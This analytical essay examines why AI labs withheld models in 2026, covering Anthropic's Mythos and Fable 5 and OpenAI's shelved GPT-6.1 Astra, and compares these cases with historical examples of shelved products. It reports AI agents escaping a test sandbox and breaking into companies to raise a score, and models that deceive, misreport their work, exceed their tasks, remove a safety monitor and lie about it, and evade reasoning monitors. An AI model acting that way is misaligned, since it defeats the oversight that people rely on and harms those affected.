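According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic sold the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, but when a customer asked about certain subjects in hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passed the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Fortune reported that at least 95 percent of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, so most customers would not have noticed.

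Classifiers controlled what was passed on. These are smaller AI systems that check each request and answer for signs of danger. Anthropic set them to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that a person who tricked them slightly would usually reach only harmless material. As a result, they blocked some ordinary questions from programmers and security workers, some of whom complained.

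Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch, which partly explains how it went from having no adequate safeguards to selling the model in eighteen days. It also had a commercial reason to hurry, because GPT-5.5 was already on sale. No public evidence shows whether the extra staff or the competition mattered more. Axios reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 beat competing models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark. If that is right, the company kept its technical lead despite waiting nine weeks.

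### The government's order

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether in the United States or abroad. The order used export controls, the laws that restrict sales of sensitive technology to other countries. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, said this was the first known time the US had used export controls in this way.

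CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require Anthropic to shut the models off for Americans. Anthropic did so because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it disagreed with the order but would comply. It argued that no leading lab could launch anything if regulators recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak.

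The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result. But it named the models, and the government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

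The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to set aside computing power for their tests. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 in June without needing anyone's approval, but this time the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

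OpenAI came under similar pressure. Sobhan reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) that OpenAI was asked to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. OpenAI released the model generally in July.

| Period in 2026 | What was withheld | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April to 9 June | Mythos Preview, from everyone outside Glasswing | Anthropic |
| From 9 June | Mythos 5, from everyone except vetted organisations | Anthropic, working with the government |
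| 12 June to 1 July | Fable 5, from foreign nationals | The government |
| 12 June to 1 July | Fable 5, from Americans | Anthropic, in order to comply |
| Until July | GPT-5.6, from everyone except vetted partners | OpenAI, at the government's request |

The first row is not entirely clear-cut, because the Wall Street Journal reported in late April that the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had already decided against a general release, but after that it would have had to disregard the White House to widen access quickly.

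### How many flaws got fixed

When Anthropic announced the project, it said in a technical post that more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. By 22 May its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, but the number fixed is known in only a few cases. The best result came from Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

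Open-source software did much worse. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model estimated that it had found 6,202 serious flaws. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of them:

- 1,587 were real, or 90.6 percent
- 1,094 were real and serious, or 62.4 percent.

If the second figure holds for all 6,202, nearly 3,900 of them are real and serious flaws. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75.

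Maintainers of open-source projects, who are often volunteers, took an average of two weeks to fix a serious flaw. Some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The company also had to check each finding before reporting it, to spare maintainers false alarms. But businesses using a Claude security tool built on the public model Opus 4.7 fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, because they were repairing their own code. The people available to make repairs seem to have mattered more than which model found the flaws.

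Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, examined Anthropic's public records nearly five months after the launch. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he counted 26,153 findings, of which the detailed ledger marked 202 as fixed. Anthropic's summary page listed 421 fixes, which is still only 1.6 percent of the findings. Neither count includes what Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5 percent serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent, so the original numbers probably overstated the danger.

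At the rate of 421 fixes in five months, repairing 3,900 serious flaws would take almost four years, or longer, since some of the 421 were not serious. A wait of nine weeks, or even Graham's 18 months, was unlikely to be enough for open-source software. The wait did help companies like Mozilla that had engineers ready to make repairs. It also gave Anthropic time to build the classifiers, which may have protected more people than the repairs did, because an unfixed flaw is harder to attack if the best public model refuses to help.

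Anthropic still separates public customers from vetted ones. On 6 October 2026 it expanded its programme for security professionals to three tiers of access, covering its newest models as well as Claude Mythos 5.1. It said Glasswing's members would move into one of these tiers.

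## GPT-6.1 Astra and the models kept for internal use, 2026

Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI shelved the model because of how the model itself behaved, whereas Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview less than six months earlier because of what attackers might do with it.

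### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

The shelved model was an upgrade to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September after delays. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser) had escaped a locked test environment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that they broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a test of hacking skill. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some training for two weeks and held back one large training run until 28 August while it improved its isolation and monitoring.

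OpenAI also built a test for the same behaviour. It took the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the real attack, tried to attack them in 56 percent of tests. GPT-6 Astra never did, which set a high standard for its successor, though OpenAI ran these tests itself and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

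OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than GPT-6 Astra, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe.

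The new model was better than the old one at completing complex tasks. OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", where a model stops before the work is finished. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, a model that stops at every obstacle is not much use, but one that pushes through them all will sometimes do things nobody authorised. Making the model more persistent may have caused the problem, though OpenAI had not yet established the cause when it announced the decision.

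It is therefore debatable whether OpenAI shelved a better product. A company that lets a model work unattended for hours depends on the model's own account of what it did, and an inaccurate account could harm the company more than an unfinished task. This gave OpenAI a commercial reason to wait as well as a safety reason. OpenAI was also under scrutiny for earlier incidents, including one in which an experimental model got into an Australian health database. Another incident, this time with a model on public sale, would have been very damaging. All these motives favoured holding back, so it is unclear from the decision which mattered most.

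Cannibalisation is an unlikely motive. When OpenAI did replace GPT-6 Astra in November, it charged 20 percent less for the new model.

OpenAI could not easily have used Anthropic's solution for Fable 5, which was to pass dangerous questions to a weaker model. That works when the danger is confined to certain subjects, but a model that oversteps its instructions can do so during a routine task such as tidying a spreadsheet. Vetting customers would not have solved this either, because the behavior could have harmed an honest customer as easily as a dishonest one.

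### What went on sale instead

OpenAI still upgraded its cheaper line. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at its developer conference, a few weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Sol, which OpenAI recommends for everyday work, cost a fifth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra.

By mid-November Google had launched Gemini 4 Carbon, which cost less than GPT-6 Astra, alongside the restricted Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the date on its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

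The scores below come from the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) reported them at the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra. Prices are in dollars per million input and output tokens.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Price | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10 and $50 | about 57 |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra | shelved | none |
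| a few weeks after GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 and $10 | none given |
| by mid-November | Gemini 4 Carbon | below GPT-6 Astra's | 60 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 | 65 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 and $40 | 62 |

GPT-6.1 Astra has no score on the index, but it would probably have scored between the Astra models before and after it. If so, Fable 5.2 beat it 42 days after OpenAI shelved it, and Gemini 4 Carbon may have matched it sooner. That is too little time for either company to have built its model in response to OpenAI's decision, so both would have launched anyway. GPT-6.1 Astra would have had a few weeks at most on the market before the rival models came out.

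The ranking also depends on the test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5 percent of the cost. That comparison leaves out nine tasks on which Anthropic's system switched to another model. Customers who cared most about cost may therefore have preferred OpenAI's model even though Anthropic's led the index.

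OpenAI's own customers did not wait long either. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, customers would have had it 17 to 47 days before GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

It is less clear whether the delay produced a better-behaved model. The writer Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend), but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This resembles one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning.

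OpenAI seems to have required its new model to behave roughly as well as GPT-6 Astra, and then accepted somewhat worse behavior. GPT-6 Astra was itself an imperfect standard. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that one of its GPT-6 Astra agents had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

### Models with no planned release

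OpenAI had meant to sell GPT-6.1 Astra, but Anthropic has described a model that it did not intend to sell. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company disclosed in an August risk report that an unreleased model, which it called Model 2, appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5. Staff saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, although it was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. They used both Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, for long tasks with tools and for generating data.

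Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release. This is a reasonable explanation, since most laboratories build more prototypes than products. But Anthropic's staff already relied on Model 2, whereas Kodak's engineers did not use Sasson's 1975 camera in their daily work, so Anthropic was shelving something that plainly worked.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of serious harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It was less sure of its assessment of Model 2 than of earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

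OpenAI has unreleased models too. In September it announced that one more powerful than GPT-6 Astra had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) gives two more examples of what unreleased models could do. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, which the mathematician then presented. An OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs.

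Mills reported on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates there who spoke to Axios. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. An intermediate proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use. Outsiders might still benefit from them through products for business, science or mathematics.

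The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show what most employees at either company think, but their technical worry is consistent with what OpenAI has published. Developers have relied on models writing out their reasoning, which lets a monitor catch a model planning to break a rule. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for the monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had already reported in September that GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to.

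Neither company endorsed the proposal. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic had also delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

The Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's point. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased, unnamed OpenAI model played a key role in it, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only a week later. OpenAI has since deactivated that model and now requires models to pass an alignment test before its own staff may use them. A model could still pass that test and fail the one for release, because OpenAI's bar is, according to Jain, particularly high for models that go to users.

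### What a lab gains from a model it does not sell

Hickman's recorder earned AT&T almost nothing after management stopped the work. The camera that Sasson and Hills built in 1989 did not help Kodak make film. An AI lab can get more from a shelved model, because a good model can do much of the lab's own work, such as writing code, running experiments and preparing training data. The lab can then use the results to build its next model.

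Anthropic said in June that Claude had written more than 80 percent of its internal code. StartupCafe's *Anthropic lansează modelul AI Fable 5.2* reports that by November the figure was over 90 percent, with engineers supervising. People still had to decide what to build and check the code, so the company didn't necessarily work ten times as fast. The research group METR has tried to measure the effect on speed more directly and, according to Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, estimated that internal models roughly double the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, with a lot of uncertainty.

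If the estimate is right, six months with these models would give Anthropic as much progress as a year at the old pace. But its main rivals also have internal models. If a rival's models multiplied its pace by 1.8 instead of 2 (a hypothetical figure), the rival would make 10.8 months' progress in the same six months, and Anthropic would gain little more than a month on it. Anthropic would gain much more on a company with no strong model of its own.

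OpenAI's account suggests a smaller effect. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote in November that the company's progress had accelerated steeply in 2026, but he attributed this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation. He and METR looked at different companies and measures, so both could be right.

Some of the benefit also comes from models that anyone can buy, such as GPT-6.2 Sol, which many OpenAI employees use as their default. Withholding a model gives a lab an advantage only where that model can do something public ones cannot.

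The advantage of a withheld model can disappear quickly, and a model that a lab held back a few months ago may already be worse than the one it sells. Anthropic used about 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, and they finished in 30 hours. An earlier research version of Claude had taken 11 days, almost nine times as long.

Internal use nevertheless makes shelving more attractive. In the earlier worked example, shelving paid only if the probability p of a rival's launch was below one third. Suppose being the only user of the product is worth another 12 a year. This counts only the gain from keeping the product from others, since the firm could also use it after a launch. Shelving now earns 112 − 60p on average and launching still earns 90 − 30p, so shelving pays until p reaches about 73 percent.

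A lab may also share an unreleased model with chosen partners. Denar reports that some partners had access to Fable 5.2 before its launch. The start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof in quantum computing theory that it had obtained with "an unreleased Anthropic model", and Anthropic would not say whether this was Fable 5.2. Public information therefore does not always show whether a lab is using a model only internally or also offering it to selected partners.

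### How rivals copy a model through its answers

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, gives a lab another reason to withhold a model. A rival can send the stronger model a large number of questions and tasks, then train its own model to predict the answers. These answers are worked examples of things the rival's model cannot yet do, so the rival gets the results of expensive research without repeating it.

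This can be cheap. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A rival that asked it a million questions of 200 tokens each and got answers of 2,000 tokens each would pay $1,600 for the questions and $80,000 for the answers. The number of answers is invented, and a serious attempt might need many more. Even 100 times as many would cost about $8 million, which a well-funded developer could afford.

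The copy is usually incomplete. The rival gets a record of how the original model answered certain questions, but not its parameters, and the student model learns little about subjects the questions did not cover. The student model must also be capable enough to learn from the answers, so distillation helps a company that is slightly behind more than one that is just starting.

When a lab sells access to a model, any customer, including one who hides their identity, can try to distill it. The lab can limit how much each account may ask, look for suspicious patterns and hide the model's full reasoning, but its business still depends on selling answers. Outsiders cannot distill a model they cannot query. If the lab publishes selected results from a model it withholds, such as a mathematical proof, rivals get only a tiny sample that the lab has chosen.

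The lab can still distil the withheld model itself, by training a smaller and cheaper model on its answers, and sell the result. Some of the withheld model's abilities would then reach the market, where rivals could try to copy them.

Both leading labs strengthened their defences against unauthorised distillation in November. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic improved its safeguards against people extracting its models' abilities this way. OpenAI said eight days later that it had strengthened its own protections. This shows that the companies take copying seriously, but not how much of it succeeds.

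Nobody has proved that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on the answers of American models, which is the best-known suspicion of 2026. Two models can also resemble each other because both learned from web pages that contain a lot of AI-written text. American labs benefit from the belief that foreign rivals copy them, because it strengthens the case for restricting those rivals.

Withholding a model also doesn't stop rivals from catching up by means other than distillation, which is training on the model's answers. OpenAI matched most of Mythos Preview's hacking skills within sixteen days without needing its answers. Distillation mostly matters for companies further behind, so a lab that withholds a model can expect more protection from them than from its closest rivals.

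### What waiting costs a lab

Bloomberg (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a "heated battle" for business customers. Those customers can change suppliers more easily than a Gillette user could change razors. Fable 5.2 was available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services at launch, so a company that already used one of them could try the model without finding a new supplier. Some companies would still have to test the model and adjust their software.

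Outsiders cannot easily tell how many customers OpenAI lost by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but price changes hint that it was under pressure. Anthropic cut Fable from $10 and $50 per million tokens to $8 and $40, below the price of GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Fable. OpenAI said the new model needed fewer tokens to do the same work, so it may have planned a price cut anyway.

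How much a delay costs depends on whether customers come back. Suppose a lab earns $1 billion a month from its best model, and 5 percent of that revenue moves to a rival with a better one. If a seven-week delay ends and all the customers return, the lab has lost about $80 million. If none return, it loses $600 million a year for as long as they would otherwise have stayed. (These figures are invented.)

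OpenAI limited its losses by continuing to sell GPT-6 Astra and by improving Sol. Its customers missed an upgrade, whereas Google had no chatbot on sale in 2021. A lab that kept every future frontier model to itself would be in a weaker position, because its public models would fall further behind its rivals' each month. It would have to earn enough from products and discoveries made with the withheld models to pay for the next ones.

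Both companies also needed investors' confidence that autumn. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off its stock market listing until the next year, while Anthropic was days away from its own. Investors wanted growth, which was a reason to launch, but they would also have disliked another incident like the one at Hugging Face, which was a reason not to.

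### Why the labs do not want to slow down alone

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pledge with that exception applies only when a pause would hurt the company relatively little.

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide by agreement. After the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow development. It said no lab could slow down by itself because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

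Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI announced a unilateral pause in some of its work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A company can therefore manage a short pause, at least when it is near the lead, but the petition was about longer ones.

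Pachocki wrote in early September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The same month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing for shared safety standards and limits on how fast AI advances without checks, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites TechCrunch. The news agency ANI reports that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Letting in evaluators does not give rivals a lead, which may be why the companies were willing to do it without an agreement but wanted one for the other measures.

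Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, accused technology companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for compulsory outside audits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Pachocki made a more specific proposal on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) he suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its log-perplexity is

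−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives models' scores on OpenAI's main test set, where lower is better and a perfect predictor would score zero. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these models typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 and 40 percent, respectively. A model at about 0.76, or 47 percent, began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50 percent, but does not know what they will be.

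He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI. One milestone they would need to reach is a successor to the monitors that read models' reasoning. He considered this urgent because he thought AI could produce many advances in training methods "as soon as 2027", too quickly for safety research to keep up.

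OpenAI gave up some commercial advantage by publishing its scores, since they show rivals where it stands. But the scores are hard to turn into a common limit because OpenAI measured them on its own internal code, which other companies do not have. Pachocki acknowledged that a model can become more capable through longer reasoning without its perplexity falling, so a lab could stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous model. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief objected that the labs' scores are not directly comparable, and researchers at Google DeepMind said that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date. The Vanguard USA noted that neither his post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentioned any other developer agreeing to the plan.

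The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest the companies have come to a joint commitment. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes it as a framework for self-regulation with four layers of oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Altman said that discussing perplexity could further the accord's goal of common standards, which suggests that the accord did not already contain limits like Pachocki's. Companies that agreed on such limits would also need legal advice, since officials had encouraged American carmakers to cooperate on smog controls and the government still sued them for agreeing to delay.

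## What decided how long shelving lasted

In the eight cases, rivals took from sixteen days to nineteen years to sell something comparable. Some cases have more than one catch-up time because the time depends on which product or country one counts.

| Case | Motive | Who else could build it | Barrier | Catch-up time | Result for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs recorder | Fear that people would telephone less | German and Swiss firms, later American ones | AT&T's ban on attaching outside equipment | 2 years in Switzerland, about 16 in the United States | Kept its telephone business and lost little |
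| Kodak digital camera | Protecting film, and doubt about the market | Any large electronics firm | Almost none, apart from the quality of chips | 10 to 19 years after 1976 | Over a decade more of film profits, then a bankruptcy that had other causes too |
| Gillette stainless blade | Protecting carbon blades | Wilkinson, Schick, American Safety Razor | A patent, which Gillette licensed | About 2 years | Lower profits and market share, but still the leader |
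| Questcor and Synacthen | Protecting Acthar | Three other bidders for the American rights | Exclusive rights and the need for drug approval | At most about 11 years | Probably profitable, even after a $100 million settlement |
| Smog controls | Cost, with little demand from buyers | Each carmaker, and parts and chemical companies | Agreement among the carmakers | 1 year alleged for crankcase controls; outsiders' exhaust systems won approval in 1964 | No fine, but a ban on such agreements |
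| Language models, 2019 to 2023 | Fear of misuse or of a race; for Google, quality and perhaps advertising | Several labs, and two students in the case of GPT-2 | Skill and computing power | 6 months for GPT-2, 1.5 to nearly 3 years for Google's chatbot, about 3 months for Claude | Google and Anthropic gave up a chance to be first |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Fear of attacks on software | OpenAI | Skill and computing power | 16 days for ordinary hacking tasks, longer for exploits | Kept its technical lead, by its own account |
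| GPT-6.1 Astra | The model overstepped its instructions | Anthropic and Google | Skill and computing power | 42 days or less | Lost a few weeks' sales of an upgrade |

Rivals can take a long time to catch up even when a firm has no strong barrier. Canon took ten years to bring out an electronic camera after Kodak's managers saw Sasson's prototype, but Canon needed better chips, and Kodak did almost nothing to stop it. AT&T and Questcor seem to be the only firms in the table that kept capable competitors out of a market for about a decade. Both had help from public authorities, since regulators approved AT&T's rule and Questcor's competitors needed drug approval.

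### Control of a network

AT&T's control over telephone customers hindered every maker of answering machines, however good the machines were, but it did not extend to tape recorders. None of the other firms had this kind of control. Customers could buy Wilkinson's razor blades, and businesses could switch to another AI model, without their old supplier's permission.

None of the other firms had this kind of control. People could buy Wilkinson's blades, and a business could switch to another AI model, without the old supplier's permission.

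### Patents

American law lets a patent owner stop others from using an invention that the owner does not use itself. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Continental Paper Bag Company v. Eastern Paper Bag Company* (1908). Eastern owned a patent on a machine that folded the bottoms of paper bags, but never put the machine into production. Its competitor Continental used a similar machine with commercial success. Both designs swung a folding plate against a rotating cylinder, and differed in which part gave way to keep the two in contact. The lower courts found the designs equivalent, so Continental had infringed.

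Continental argued that Eastern should be able to claim damages but not an injunction, a court order that would stop Continental using its machines. It said Eastern had left the patent idle because, after the cost of new machines, it could make more money with its old ones, even if the new ones might have made better bags. The justices were willing to assume this was true. They doubted that it was unreasonable for a company to avoid the cost of re-equipping a factory, and noted that nobody had complained that bags were scarcer or more expensive. They wrote that keeping competitors out was "of the very essence of the right" a patent gives. They left open whether the public interest could ever justify refusing an injunction. Justice Harlan dissented because he thought it did in this case.

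The U.S. Supreme Court has since made injunctions harder to get. In *eBay Inc. et al. v. MercExchange, L. L. C* (2006), it held that a patent owner must show that it has suffered harm money cannot repair, that the balance of hardship favours an injunction, and that an injunction would not damage the public interest. But it said that courts cannot refuse one merely because the owner does not use the patent. A firm protecting an older product could still argue that a rival's sales would do that product lasting damage. If a court awarded only money, the rival could pay and keep selling, much as Wilkinson paid Gillette.

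Firms leave many patents unused. Torrisi, Gambardella and colleagues (2016), in *Used, blocking and sleeping patents*, surveyed inventors in Europe, Israel, Japan and the United States about applications to the European Patent Office that dated from 2003 to 2005. About 23,000 replied, a response rate of 20 percent. The main analysis covers some 8,100 patents and pending applications from businesses:

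- Firms had used 60.6 percent, in their own products or processes or by licensing them, selling them or starting a company.
- Another 26.3 percent were unused, and the inventor said that blocking competitors had been an important reason for applying.
- The remaining 13.1 percent were unused and had no such purpose.

Large firms held almost twice the share of unused blocking patents that small and medium-sized firms did. The share was higher in chemicals and pharmaceuticals, at 33 percent, than in electrical and mechanical engineering, at 27 percent. This difference between industries fits the Questcor case, since a few patents can protect a whole drug, while a telephone may need hundreds held by different companies.

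Inventors said that blocking competitors was an important reason for 67 percent of the patents. Firms left about 39 percent of those unused, compared with about 40 percent of the rest, so wanting to block competitors seems to have made little difference to whether a firm used its invention. These figures therefore don't mean that firms shelved a quarter of their inventions to hold back competitors. *Win, lose or draw?* (Walsh, Lee and Jung, 2016), a survey of American inventors, found that 17 percent of patents were unused and at least partly meant to block others, but only 3 percent had no other purpose. The survey also found that unused blocking patents were more common where patents gave stronger protection, competition was greater and firms were larger.

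Neither survey shows whether the unused inventions were better than what the firms were selling. Torrisi and colleagues dropped about 40 percent of the business responses because an answer was missing or the inventor did not know how the firm had used the patent. They ran the survey four to eight years after the inventions, so firms may have used some of the unused ones later. The share of patents that cover a better product the owner chose not to sell is probably far below 26 percent.

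### Regulatory approval

The need for approval slows every competitor, including one with a different molecule that no patent covers, as in the Synacthen case.

Approval can also end a delay if the regulator accepts applications from anyone, as California's smog board did.

A lab that withholds an AI model would gain little from an approval requirement if its rivals could get approved first. The requirement would help a lab whose model was already on sale while others waited for approval. It would also help a lab that wanted to withhold a model if the requirement made every rival's launch slower or less likely.

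### Agreement among rivals

The carmakers' agreement was weak because it left out the companies that built catalysts. The informal restraint among developers who had copied GPT-2 was weak in the same way, because it left out the two students.

An agreement among the leading labs could last longer than one firm's restraint, but how long would depend on how quickly labs outside the agreement could catch up.

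### Secrecy and the cost of entry

Most of the older cases involved little secrecy. AT&T published the dimensions of Hickman's tape, Kodak patented Sasson's camera and Google published the transformer. Patents require disclosure, so a firm usually has to choose between patenting an idea and keeping it secret. Unlike a secret, a patent stops rivals who make the same discovery independently, but a secret can outlast a patent if nobody else discovers it.

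Secrecy delayed copies of GPT-2 only briefly, and it is even weaker when a developer shares the model itself. In early 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to Llama, a language model whose parameters it had not made public. About a week later someone posted them online, and by the end of the year start-ups and academic groups had built 30 percent of their new language models on Llama or its direct descendants. A lab that runs its model on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, takes less risk.

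The cost of matching a technology varied enormously. Computing for the students' copy of GPT-2 would have cost about $50,000, while Meta planned to have 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. Most companies and universities can't spend that much, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can all train frontier models already, so the high cost does little to protect them from one another.

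A company that follows may also need less computing power than the leader did. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing power to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, as the Chinese company Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored nearly as well on Epoch AI's general index of ability. However, the GPT-5 estimate is speculative, and GPT-5 was no longer the best model when Kimi K2.5 came out.

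### The cases nobody hears about

Rivals' launches make many cases of shelving famous, while a successful secret may leave no record, and this can seriously distort the picture. Suppose firms had shelved 100 technologies and rivals had matched 50 of them within five years. If the public learned about 45 of those 50 but only 5 of the others, 90 percent of the known cases would have lasted less than five years, although the true figure was half. (These numbers are invented.)

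Some cases, such as AT&T's and Questcor's, became known through archives and lawsuits rather than through a rival's product. AI labs have often announced that they were withholding a model, but they choose which ones to mention, so outsiders cannot know how many models like Anthropic's Model 2 they have not described.

Famous cases can also make shelving seem to last longer than it usually does, because an invention shelved for sixty years makes a better story than one launched six months late.

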